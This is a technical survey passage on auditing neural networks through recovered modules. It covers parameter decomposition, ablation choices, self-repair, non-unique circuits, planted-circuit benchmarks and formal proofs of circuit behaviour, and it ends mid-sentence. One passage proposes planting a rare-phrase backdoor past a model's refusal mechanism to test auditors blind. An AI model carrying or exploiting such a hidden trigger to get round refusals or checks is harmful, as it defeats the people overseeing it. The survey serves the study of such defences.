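ASPD ties each component to a feature in the activations, similar to a sparse autoencoder feature, and switches the component on only when that feature is active. It trains the components to reproduce the matrix's output, whereas VPD trains them using changes in the model's final output. Cao and colleagues also removed components from the Qwen matrix to change a chosen feature. With ASPD components, the effect was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as with random components. With VPD components, it was slightly less concentrated than with random ones.

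VPD may have done badly partly because of its settings. Each decomposition trained on only 2 billion tokens, and VPD's developers say it needs extensive tuning. ASPD did better, but Cao and colleagues left out the losses that make components add up to the original weights and keep the output stable when any combination of unimportant components is removed, because adding them gave mixed or worse results. An ASPD component can therefore be easy to interpret without being part of an exact division of the network, which is a problem for auditors.

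GPT-2 small, with about 124 million parameters, seems to be the largest language model that anyone has decomposed throughout its layers. Cao and colleagues divided its 72 weight matrices into 442,368 components. The largest model decomposed under VPD's stricter requirements is the 67-million-parameter one. The work on Gemma and Qwen covers much bigger models, but only one matrix in each, so it provides little evidence about how mechanisms work together across a large model.

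### From routines to modules

Even a perfect subcomponent would usually be too small to be a module that an auditor cares about. Bushnaq and colleagues use 14 subcomponents to summarise how the 67-million-parameter model predicts the closing bracket in "<u, v>", and the full calculation involves many more. Removing one of the 14 lowers the bracket's probability from 0.55 to 0.16, removing another lowers it to 0.24, and removing both lowers it to 0.05. The model then favours other closing symbols.

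Editing experiments also suggest that subcomponents have small, specific functions. Bushnaq and colleagues successfully edited one to make the model complete emoticons with a surprised face, but they had chosen an easy case, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples caused fewer side effects. A hackathon project, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, reports better results after training only the one subcomponent associated exclusively with German. But six subcomponents in a single matrix respond to the beginnings of emoticons, so even a function this small can involve several subcomponents.

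To find larger components, Bushnaq and colleagues group subcomponents that are important on the same tokens. They start with each one in its own group and merge groups to reduce

cost = Σ s × (log₂ k + αr)

where k is the number of groups, s is the number of tokens on which a group is important, and r is the number of subcomponents in it. The logarithm is the cost of saying which group a token needs, and αr is the cost of describing what the group contains. Suppose there are 10,000 groups, and two single subcomponents are each important on 100 tokens, including 50 that they share. Separately they cost about 200 × (13.3 + α). Merged, they are important on 150 tokens and cost about 150 × (13.3 + 2α), which is cheaper if α is below about 6.6. The researcher's choice of α therefore affects how large the groups become, and Bushnaq and colleagues say they did not tune it carefully. They rarely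 used the groups in their analysis. The groups also varied between runs, with an average similarity of only 0.32.

In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner compared ways of grouping subcomponents. Grouping them by shared activity, rather than by how the output responds to changes in each one, recovered the known mechanisms. It also remained the preferred method on the 67-million-parameter model. Mayner had predicted that the response-based measure would work best, which makes this evidence more useful, but it doesn't show that the groups in a language model are modules.

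Shared activity is similar to cohesion, but it doesn't measure coupling. A routine for grammar and one for topic might both be active on nearly every token without doing the same job. The method also compares importance only at the same token, so it can miss an attention mechanism whose parts work at different tokens. An auditor could instead use the subcomponents as nodes in a dependency graph, measure how they influence each other, and look for groups with little influence between them. Bushnaq and colleagues already use gradients to estimate these influences for individual prompts, although gradients can miss large effects, as explained earlier. The graph would have about 10,000 nodes, so clustering all of it should be feasible.

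### Whether the remainder is small enough to ignore

Leaving out the tiny difference between the original weights and the sum of VPD's subcomponents raises the loss by 0.01. An auditor who wants a general picture of the model can probably ignore this, but the rise is equivalent to losing 18% of the model's training, and a small average increase doesn't rule out a larger effect on some rare behaviour. VPD also doesn't decompose the table that converts tokens into activations and back, which contains more than half of the model's parameters. That table is easier to inspect than the layers, but an audit still has to include it.

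The subcomponents that VPD labels unimportant for a given token are a much bigger concern. Removing all of them raises the loss by 0.23, and removing certain combinations ruins the predictions. An attacker who can only write prompts can't remove subcomponents, so the search results don't describe a practical attack. But an auditor who says that a decision depends only on a few listed subcomponents also claims that the others don't matter. VPD's results don't support that claim for the model as a whole, and a proof of it would have to account for everything not on the list.

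## Testing whether a module boundary is real

Software engineers can find out how a program is divided without a clustering tool by guessing its structure and checking the guess against the code. *Software Reflexion Models* (Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan, 1995) describes how. The engineer draws a diagram of the modules and the calls expected between them, then writes a map that assigns files or functions to modules. A tool extracts the real calls from the code and sorts the links into convergences (expected and found), divergences (found but not expected) and absences (expected but not found).

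Suppose an engineer thinks that a shop's program passes each request from an interface module to an authorisation module and then to a payment module, which writes to a log. The tool might report this:

| Link | Expected | Calls found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface → Authorisation | Yes | 12 | Convergence |
| Authorisation → Payment | Yes | 3 | Convergence |
| Interface → Payment | No | 1 | Divergence |
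| Payment → Log | Yes | 0 | Absence |

The one unexpected call matters most to an auditor, because it could make a payment that nobody authorised. The absence may mean that the program doesn't log payments, or only that the engineer forgot to map the logging file. Maps are often incomplete, and code they leave out can't produce a divergence. In *Extending and Managing Software Reflexion Models* (Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan, 1997), the result for the compiler gcc covers 10,583 of the 32,098 calls and variable references that the tool extracted.

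An unexpected link between modules can be deliberate. A developer who knew other versions of Unix used the method to study how NetBSD manages memory, and found that its file system called a module named Pager directly. The developer looked at the calls and concluded that they were deliberate optimisations.

The largest test was at Microsoft, where an engineer wanted to extract a component from Excel, which had about 1.2 million lines of C. The engineer checked a diagram against almost 120,000 calls and data references several times a day for four weeks. The map had almost 1,000 entries according to the 1995 paper and over 1,600 according to the 1997 paper, presumably because the engineer kept adding to it. *Assisting an Experimental Reengineering of Excel with Reflexion Models* (Murphy and Notkin, 1996) reports that the engineer planned the work faster and more confidently than expected with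 conventional techniques. Lecture slides from the University of Washington quote the engineer as saying that the method "definitely confirmed suspicions about the structure of Excel".

This is one person's opinion of one experimental project, with no comparison group. The engineer also left many mismatches uninvestigated, almost all in parts of Excel that didn't matter for the task. That was a sensible use of time, but an auditor who claims that nothing else can reach the payment module has to investigate every mismatch that might lead to it.

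### Turning the check into an experiment

A list of connections is much less useful for a network, because nearly every part has some path to every later part, so the tool would report divergences almost everywhere. The auditor has to test for influence instead. The auditor should first state a hypothesis that specifies which neurons or subspaces belong to the module, what the module computes and what information may cross its boundary. The auditor then replaces activity that is irrelevant under the hypothesis and measures how much the output changes.

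For example, an auditor might claim that a module reads the amount of a payment and passes on only whether it exceeds £100. To test this, the auditor runs the network on a request for £150 but replaces the module's output with its output from a request for £900. Both amounts exceed £100, so the network's answer should stay the same. If it changes, the module passes on more than the auditor claimed. If the replacement output comes from a request for £20 instead, the network should treat the £150 request as if it were below £100. If it doesn't, the module may not compute what the auditor thinks, or the rest of the network may get the same information by another route.

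Researchers call each of these swaps an interchange intervention. Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research proposed in 2022, makes many at once. The researcher replaces each relevant activation with one from an input that is equivalent under the hypothesis, replaces irrelevant activations with ones from random inputs, and measures how much of the network's performance remains. In causal abstraction, the researcher writes the hypothesis as a small program and makes the same swap in the program and the network, including swaps that should change the answer. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the program's and network's outputs match.

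Passing either test is weak evidence if the hypothesis allows the module to pass on too much information. If the auditor had said the module may pass on the exact amount, a change in the answer after the £900 swap would not count against the claim. The tests also cover only the inputs someone tries, which is why some researchers want formal guarantees instead.

### What to put in place of an activation

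Researchers usually replace an activation with zero, with its average over many inputs (mean ablation) or with its value on another input (resampling). These methods can give completely different answers. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked the small language model Qwen3-0.6B ten multiple-choice questions about capital cities and picked 12 neurons that seemed important. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held for rephrased questions and ten new ones.

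The model needed a nearly constant signal from these neurons, which look like part of a module for capital cities, but there is no sign that the signal contained anything about the particular city. Their activations were typically about 2.5 and varied by only about 0.1 from question to question. When Yavuz replaced these activations with their average values, or with their values from other capital questions, the model's preference barely changed.

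Resampling is therefore better for testing what information crosses a boundary. However, like the influence measures described earlier, it can miss a dependency that matters only on rare inputs, so the auditor needs many kinds of source input, including ones an attacker might write.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, explain why the three methods disagree. They study models that judge statements true or false, and pair each statement with a nearly identical one that has the opposite answer. If a neuron's activation is a on the original statement and m is the midpoint between the two statements' activations, replacing a with v gives a dose of

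λ = (v − m) / (a − m)

A dose of 1 leaves the signal alone, 0 removes it and −1 reverses it. Take a neuron with an activation of 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so that m is 3:

| Replacement | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Partner's activation | −1 | −1 |
| Average over a whole dataset, 2.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Zero | −3 | +3 |

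Setting this neuron to zero makes the true statement look far more false than a normal false statement does, and it triples the signal on the false one. Zeroing therefore doesn't remove the neuron's signal, and an auditor who averaged over both statements could easily misread the result.

The replacement value also affects automatic searches for circuits. One search tool, ACDC, removes a connection if doing so hardly changes the output. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026), ACDC kept an average of about 353 connections when the replacement values were activations from other inputs, and about 2,195 when they were zeros, with the same threshold.

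Researchers then grade a circuit by its faithfulness, meaning how well it reproduces the network's behaviour after they ablate everything else. *CircuitKIT* (2026) warns that changing the type of ablation can even reverse the ranking of search methods. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists five more choices that a researcher has to make:

- how large the parts are
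- whether to ablate whole parts or single connections
- which tokens to include
- whether to damage a normal run or repair a damaged one
- whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it

The published studies that it compares all differ from each other in at least one of the six.

Whether a test keeps whole parts or individual connections matters most for a module boundary, because an interface consists of connections. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, compared two ways of testing the same circuits. The stricter test kept only the connections that the search had selected. The looser test, which is closer to common practice, kept every outgoing connection of any part with at least one selected connection. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher under the looser test. An auditor who used it could approve a narrow interface when the module's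 behavior depends on many unlisted connections.

### When other parts make up for the damage

Even with a good replacement value, an ablation can make a part look less important than it is. Suppose part A adds 5 to the score of the right answer and part B adds 1. If B adds 4 instead of 1 once A is gone, ablating A lowers the total from 6 to 4, so A seems to add only 2. Researchers call this compensation self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that ablating one attention layer of a language model could cause another to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that might have taught them to cope with missing parts. The paper also found that ablating a layer usually affected only a few later layers, which is encouraging for the search for modules.

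Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating parts were already offsetting the ablated part before the ablation, rather than responding to damage. They call such a part a counterweight. In the example, B's contribution could always be 4 − 0.6 × A, which is 1 when A is 5 and 4 when A is 0. B's contribution would then rise after the ablation only because A no longer reduces it.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the correct verdict. They changed the signal in these neurons in steps and measured the contributions of 81 other neurons and directions that the signal could influence. Of these, 68 had a reliable linear response, with 52 opposing the change in the signal and 16 moving in the same direction. Lines fitted at three signal levels also predicted the responses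 at levels in between, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

This is good evidence, at least for this task, against a backup system that switches on only when part of the network is damaged. But the researchers chose directions that promote or suppress words about truth, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere. The relationship is also linear only within the normal range of the signal. An earlier study concluded that self-repair is noisy and probably has several causes, and one type of task isn't enough to settle whether that is right.

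Some compensation between neighbouring layers seems to be normal. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, a layer tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had added to the residual stream. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' additions averaged about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions and unrelated random directions would usually fall within about 0.02 of zero. When they doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and when they removed the output, the next layer added back part of what was missing, especially early in the model.

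Patrawala and colleagues caution that removing a whole layer's output puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, so this last effect may have another cause. They found no such cancelling in GPT-2, where Ahmad and colleagues did find counterweights, so cancelling can't explain all self-repair. Still, a single layer is probably a poor module in the five families, because its neighbour cancels part of its output.

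An auditor can separate direct effects from compensation by holding later parts at their original activations during the ablation. In the example, freezing B at 1 shows the full drop of 5. Ablating A and B together is then worthwhile, since a part that compensates for a module belongs either inside that module or on the list of things the module's interface affects. If the counterweight account is right, the auditor can find many of these parts without removing anything. Ahmad and colleagues could partly predict the strength of the response from the weights alone, with a rank correlation of 0.73.

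### Several explanations for the same behaviour

Many different boundaries can pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to report whether exactly one of its two inputs was 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and 85 circuits gave the right answer on their own. They then found an average of 536 consistent ways per circuit to read each neuron as a logical operation, such as "and" or "or".

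They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for the task and searching the network for places where either could be running. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm, though the two can't both be the correct account of the same computation.

The problem was worse in larger networks. As the number of neurons per hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding operations beyond about four didn't reduce it further. These networks are tiny, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models could behave differently.

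Chen and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2. In their main task, the model reads the start of a sentence, such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", and has to prefer "Mary" to "John". They searched for a circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, with only 96 in common, and both chose the right name every time. Across 20 such searches, 7,382 connections appeared in at least one circuit and only 11 appeared in all 20.

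Chen and colleagues conclude that the task has no single mechanism, but their other results make this less clear. The circuits shared 11 connections that were more than 90% accurate by themselves, and three of those connections alone reached 86.7%. So the circuits may differ mostly in connections that contribute little. Chen and colleagues reply that even these three connections aren't essential, because they found good circuits without them when they treated two word orders as separate tasks.

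Ablating one connection at a time would miss the core, just as it would miss the six-neuron group that Shilov and colleagues found. Removing any one of the three connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

The number of circuits that pass depends on how strict the test is. A test that only requires choosing between two names is easy to pass, because the circuit can get everything else wrong. When Chen and colleagues used another search method and required circuits to match GPT-2's full predictions, the smallest overlap between any two circuits rose from 6% to 34%. An auditor should therefore compare a circuit's full output with the model's.

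Bayat Makou and colleagues give the most optimistic reply. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task in which the model sees a list of unrelated words, then the start of the list again, and must copy the next word. Circuits for rare and common words contained different connections, but each also worked on the other kinds of words. In the four larger models, the connections shared across most of the word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small models to use separate parts for two rules, and the tests distinguished those parts.

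So different circuits can be samples of one mechanism, and a sensible way to find it is to repeat the search and keep the connections that appear in most runs. But this was a simple copying task in which only the words changed. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, including variants with different grammar. Circuits found on one variant often failed on the other.

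Méloux and colleagues point out that having several explanations may not matter if each one predicts what the network does and helps people control it. That is reasonable for an engineer who wants to make one change, but much less reassuring for an auditor, because each explanation treats different parts of the network as irrelevant.

In a second experiment, Yavuz used questions with a hidden intermediate step, such as going from the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the first step made three small models prefer the intermediate answer (France in this example) in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, either of two non-overlapping groups of neurons could cause the switch. This was more common when the model had been unsure of its answer. For an auditor, such groups pose the same problem as the duplicate functions that Csordás and colleagues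 found.

The opposite problem is that a circuit may matter for every task, not only its own. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models. When the circuits were made of attention heads and whole neuron layers, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy about as much as ablating another task's circuit, so there was no double dissociation. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their tasks but less consistent between examples. An auditor who ablated only the circuit for the task of interest would have seen a large drop in accuracy and missed that the same parts serve the other tasks.

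### Networks with a known structure

Researchers can check these methods on networks they build to contain a particular circuit. Such networks are the closest equivalent to the certified architectures that engineers use to grade tools for recovering software structure. Tracr, for example, compiles a short piece of code directly into the weights of a transformer, so the researcher knows what every part does. However, the resulting networks are very different from trained ones, because most of their weights and activations are zero and they have no superposition.

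In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) train more realistic networks to follow the same circuits. During training, they make the same interchange intervention in both the new network and the known circuit, and penalise any difference in the output. This isn't enough by itself. Suppose the network should compute 3x + 2, and one part does so correctly while two spare parts contribute x and −x. The spare parts cancel out, so the network passes every test on the part that matters. But if x is 1 and the researcher replaces the first spare part's activation with the one it would have if x were 4, the output changes from 5 to 8.

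The researchers therefore also replace activations in the parts that should be irrelevant, and penalise any change in the output. They trained 86 networks this way, 85 from Tracr circuits and one for the task with Mary and John. The 16 networks in their main evaluation passed every swap on the validation data. Networks trained without the extra penalty often had supposedly irrelevant parts that affected the output. Auditors who change only the proposed module in their tests can miss this kind of outside influence.

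Gupta and colleagues compared five search methods on these networks. ACDC clearly beat a method that selects whole parts. A simple gradient method did poorly, but an improved version, EAP-IG, did almost as well as ACDC.

Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, added eight networks and trained a graph neural network to recognise circuit connections from examples. Its median AUROC was 0.946 on 16 networks not used in training. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen connection from the true circuit scores higher than a randomly chosen connection outside the circuit, so guessing would give 0.5. A method that learns a separate mask for each network reached 0.950.

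Even with scores this high, an auditor could miss part of the circuit. If a network has 1,000 possible connections and 20 belong to the circuit, an AUROC of 0.95 means that an average true connection ranks below about 49 false ones. Some true connections will rank much lower, and an auditor would miss those. Scores also varied between networks. For the graph neural network, a quarter of the cases scored about 0.84 or less.

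The results may not carry over to models trained normally. EAP-IG did well on the networks with known circuits, but Bayat Makou and colleagues found that its circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the original accuracy in Pythia models with more than 160 million parameters. At the same size, ACDC's circuits recovered 79% to 99%. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute EAP-IG's poor results to its scoring each connection separately, which can produce a set of connections that don't join up.

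Gupta and colleagues checked how realistic their networks were and found that ablations affected them more like normally trained networks than ablations of Tracr's networks did. But the normally trained networks in that comparison had learned the same small tasks. Each of the benchmark networks does only one job, so it has too few features to show superposition, and the one for the task with Mary and John has only six layers of four attention heads. Chen and colleagues object that these benchmarks also assume one correct circuit. That assumption is reasonable for networks trained to have one, but it means the benchmarks leave out the problem of choosing between several.

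A method that fails on these easy networks probably shouldn't be trusted on a large model, but one that succeeds may still fail there. Auditors could run a more realistic test by planting a known path in a copy of the model they are auditing. For instance, they could fine-tune the copy so that a rare phrase gets a request past the refusal module, then give the copy to a colleague who doesn't know the phrase. If the colleague tests it and finds a clean boundary, the same result on the original model is very weak evidence that its boundary is real.

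## Verifying safety one component at a time

Tests cover only the inputs that somebody tries, so a claim about every input needs a proof. A proof about a whole network is usually too hard, but engineers have a rule for assembling one from smaller proofs, called assume-guarantee reasoning. For two modules in sequence, it has three conditions:

1. For every permitted input to the system, module 1's output satisfies a condition A.
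2. For every input that satisfies A, module 2's output satisfies a condition P.
3. Nothing except module 1's output can influence module 2.

If all three hold, the system's output satisfies P for every permitted input. Module 1 guarantees A and module 2 assumes it, so A belongs to both modules' contracts. An engineer can replace module 1 with anything else that guarantees A and keep the proof for module 2.

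The rule needs more care when modules depend on each other. Suppose two modules copy each other's output, and each has the contract "if the input is at most 1, so is the output". Both could output 5 forever without breaking their contracts, because neither input is at most 1. To rule this out, the engineer also has to prove that the values start at 1 or below and that each step depends only on the step before. A language model contains a similar loop, since it takes the tokens it has already generated as input. Its permitted inputs therefore have to include anything it might generate.

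### How a small leak breaks the proof

Suppose a system's output must never exceed 3.5 in size. One engineer proves that module 1 never outputs more than 1, and another proves that module 2 never amplifies its input more than threefold. The output can't exceed 3 × 1 = 3, so the system seems safe.

Now suppose another part of the network can add up to 0.2 to module 2's input, and nobody has recorded this. (A part that compensates for others, as in self-repair, could do it.) Module 2 can then receive 1.2 and output 3.6, which is over the limit. Both engineers' proofs are still correct, and only the third condition has failed.

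An engineer who knows about the influence can repair the proof by showing that the influence never exceeds, say, 0.16, because 3 × 1.16 is 3.48. Knowing the average influence is not enough, because the output can be much higher on rare inputs. If the influence is 0.2 on one input in a thousand and zero on the rest, it averages 0.0002. Using that average gives a maximum output of 3.0006, but the output can still reach 3.6 on that one input.

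The average does support the weaker claim that the system can break its limit on at most 0.12% of inputs, since this requires an influence above about 0.167 and the average is 0.0002. This helps predict how often the system will fail in ordinary use, but it doesn't help against an attacker who looks for the failing inputs and sends only those. The same is true of any coupling score that averages over inputs.

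### Separation that engineers enforce

Safety engineers have a similar problem when several programs share a computer. For cars, they follow ISO 26262, an international standard with four integrity levels for safety-related functions, from A to D (the most demanding). If level D braking software shares a processor with less critical software, the engineers must either develop both to level D or show freedom from interference, meaning that a failure in one program can't spread to the other and violate a safety requirement. They have to consider overwritten memory, lost processing time and faulty messages. Typical protections are hardware that blocks a program from writing outside its own memory, timers that detect when a program is late, and checks on every message.

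On an aircraft computer that follows the ARINC 653 standard, each program has a fixed area of memory and fixed slots of processor time, an arrangement called partitioning. If one program gets stuck, the next still runs on schedule. Engineers can then assess the programs separately, but they must hold the partitioning software to the standard of the most critical program it protects.

In both industries, a mechanism prevents the interference. Watching a program for a month without seeing it access another program's memory would not show that it can't. Ablation tests on a neural network provide this weaker kind of evidence. No mechanism stops a layer from writing to a direction in the residual stream that another module reads.

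In the example above, an engineer could add a limiter that caps any input to module 2 at 1. The extra 0.2 would then be harmless, provided it went through the limiter. But the limiter changes the network and could make it perform worse, and in a transformer the engineer would have to find and limit every path into the module.

### Accidents between working parts

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson objects to arguing for safety one component at a time. In her view, safety is a property of a system, and accidents often happen when every part works as specified but the parts interact in a way nobody planned for. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Investigators concluded that the most likely cause was a brief false signal from the sensors in the legs as they unfolded. The software treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines while the lander was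 still in the air. Engineers knew the sensors could produce such signals, and the software did what its written requirements specified.

Modular safety cases are one reply to this objection. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Tim Kelly and others at the University of York developed a version in which each module has its own argument and a list of what that argument assumes about other modules. Someone has to check that the other modules meet those assumptions, and a separate argument covers the hazards of the whole system. For the lander, the software's list should have included "the leg sensors give a signal only after touchdown". An engineer who compared this with what was known about the sensors would have found the mismatch.

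The reply is convincing for assumptions that someone writes down, but Leveson's objection still applies to the ones nobody thinks of, which are likely to be more common in a neural network. The lander's designers could at least have said what each part was for, whereas an auditor has to infer both the purpose and the assumptions of a recovered module.

### The network as a single module

Engineers can avoid relying on uncertain boundaries inside a network by treating the whole network as one module of a larger system. Suppose a network estimates from camera images how far an aircraft is from the centre of a taxiway, and a conventional program uses the estimates to steer. The engineers might prove, without knowing anything about the network, that the aircraft stays on the taxiway as long as every estimate is within 2 metres of the truth, and this error limit becomes the network's contract.

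They then have to show that the network meets the contract, which is difficult because nobody can write down every image the camera might produce. A monitor can help by stopping the aircraft if, for example, the estimate jumps by 5 metres between two images. But this monitor won't detect a steady error of 3 metres.

The same approach can enforce some limits on a language model. If separate software blocks any payment over £100 that a person hasn't approved, the limit holds whatever happens inside the model, as long as the model has no other way to pay. This approach doesn't help with harm caused by the model's text itself, which is one reason to look for proofs about the network's internals.

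### Circuits that come with a proof

The clearest proofs about parts of a network concern small image models. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) start with the whole network and try to remove its parts one at a time. To test each part, they make a copy of the network and fix that part at zero, along with any parts they have already removed. They feed the same image to the original and the copy. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that the two networks' scores for the correct class stay within a set tolerance of each other, both for the images provided and for every image within a small distance of them. They leave the part out if the verifier succeeds and restore it otherwise.

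The simplest verifiers work out the range of values that each neuron can take, layer by layer. These ranges can be much too wide. If neurons A and B both copy an input between −1 and 1, then A − B is always 0, but their separate ranges allow anything from −2 to 2. Better verifiers keep track of how neurons vary together. They also split hard problems into cases, such as one where a neuron is on and one where it is off, but the number of cases can double with each neuron they split on.

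Hadad and colleagues compared their circuits with ones from a standard method that checks only the images provided:

| Task | Parts in the network | Parts kept, standard method | Standard circuits that held up nearby | Parts kept, with proofs | Time with proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
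| Animals and vehicles | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The standard method takes less than a second, but most of its circuits fail to match the network on some inputs close to the images used to find them. The circuits with proofs all match the network on such inputs and are only slightly larger, which is a strong argument for using proofs where possible. However, each proof covers only inputs close to three images, while the assume-guarantee rule needs a proof that covers every permitted input.

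A second experiment comes closer to testing whether an interface is complete. The researchers let the parts outside the circuit take any values they could have for images in a small region, instead of fixing them at zero, and proved that the circuit's output still stayed close to the network's. For animals and vehicles, these circuits kept an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters (91%), and an auditor gains very little from a module that large. Circuits from two standard methods were about as large in the same experiment, so the proofs did not cause the size.

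Hadad and colleagues also work out when it is safe to enlarge a circuit. Adding a part can break a circuit, for example if the part is one of two that normally cancel each other out. They prove that this can't happen if the circuit has both kinds of guarantee, the second guarantee covers at least the same images as the first, and any mixture of possible activations is also possible. An auditor who isn't sure whether a neuron belongs to such a circuit can safely include it.

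### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Understanding how a network works can also make it easier to prove things about it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 tiny transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has one attention head and no neuron layers. The transformers attend much more strongly to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to.

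There are only 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so the researchers could try them all. They compared this with shorter proofs that use more of the explanation:

| Proof | Calculations needed | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Divide the model into three paths | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also approximate what happens on each path | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The three paths determine where the head attends, what it copies, and what the last number contributes directly to the output. Dividing the model this way let Gross and colleagues prove that if it is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the related sequences with four. This proof needs about four million times fewer calculations than trying every input, and it proves an accuracy only 4.6 percentage points lower. It is probably the best evidence so far that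 dividing a network can greatly reduce the computation a proof needs.

However, the result is about accuracy, and a bound of 95.3% allows nearly 790,000 wrong answers, one of which could be enough to make a safety claim false.

A proof has to assume that whatever the explanation leaves out does as much damage as possible. When Gross and colleagues approximated several of the model's matrices separately, each error was small. But the worst possible combination of the errors was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the proof useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors in a network don't build up. The problem is likely to get worse in larger models.

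A weak bound can still be informative. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how researchers can use compact proofs to grade explanations, because a more faithful explanation leads to a tighter bound. If a plausible explanation of a module yields a weak bound, an auditor has reason to suspect that the explanation is missing something.

### Chaining proofs through a language model

Language models have many blocks in sequence, each with an attention layer and a layer of neurons, so a proof has to pass from one block to the next. Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, proves a theorem about this in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Suppose someone replaces each block i with a substitute whose output is never off by more than εᵢ, and neither the block nor its substitute ever amplifies a difference by more than a factor of Lᵢ. The error at the end of the model is then at most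 the sum, over all the blocks, of

εᵢ × Lᵢ₊₁ × Lᵢ₊₂ × … × L_last

This generalizes the earlier example. An error of 0.2 before a module that amplifies errors threefold can change the output by as much as 0.6.

For real models, the products of these limits become extremely large. Andric calculated the amplification limits for five of the 22 blocks in TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, and they ranged from about 160,000 to 600,000. If every block's limit were at the low end, an error of 0.002 in the first block could, under these limits, grow to a number with more than 100 digits. The largest error Andric measured was about 2. In another experiment, a deliberate change of about 4.3 near the end of the model grew only about tenfold by the last layer.

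The theorem also needs error limits that hold for all inputs, but Andric measured the errors on only a few prompts. The substitute blocks are copies of the original weights, so their small errors mainly show that two programs can run the same model and get almost the same result. These errors aren't evidence that anyone has understood or simplified a block.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a method closer to the assume-guarantee rule. They assign each block a box, which sets a permitted range for every number in the block's input. A verifier has to prove that for any input in the box, the block's output lies inside the next block's box. The first box covers a sentence and versions of it with some words replaced by synonyms.

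So far this works only for separate layers, mainly in GPT-2. Ladner and Althoff chose the boxes for later layers by running sample sentences through the model, and some boxes are too small to contain everything that the previous block might produce. The one at layer 6 is about five times too small. Enlarging a box widens the range of outputs that the block after it can produce, so the next box may have to grow too. Retraining the model could help, but an auditor would then have a proof about a different model.

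The proofs show that a sparse autoencoder, or a similar network trained to imitate part of the model, stays close to the original, which is not enough to show that the model is safe. For an autoencoder on layer 6 of GPT-2, special training reduced the largest error the proofs couldn't rule out by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 most active features provably stayed in the top 20 when synonyms replaced words. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2, which changes its prediction for the next token in 21% of cases when a synonym replaces a single word. An auditor who relied on the features to spot dangerous requests could miss one because of a small change in wording.

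Tighter methods track how values vary together instead of giving each value a separate range. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) use one to prove that an attention head keeps attending to the same token when the input changes slightly. They tested two GPT-2 heads that earlier researchers had identified as doing the same job, detecting repeated names. The proof succeeded on all 60 test prompts for one head but on only one prompt for the other, so heads with the same label may not be equally reliable.

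But these changes were at most 0.0005 in each number that represents a token. Even changes two to four times as large are only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the proofs don't cover any other real prompt. The results for later layers are not proofs, because they depend partly on errors estimated from samples, with a safety margin added. The researchers found no counterexamples in 450 tests.

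### Rebuilding a circuit so that a computer can check it

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, got further by changing the model. Somani trained a model the size of GPT-2 with simpler components and removed its normalisation steps. The circuit studied closes a quotation with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. Somani replaced the circuit's attention heads with short programs that select tokens by identity and position. The finished circuit has only three connections.

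In 67 seconds, a solver proved four things about this circuit for a fixed set of 1,280 prompts:

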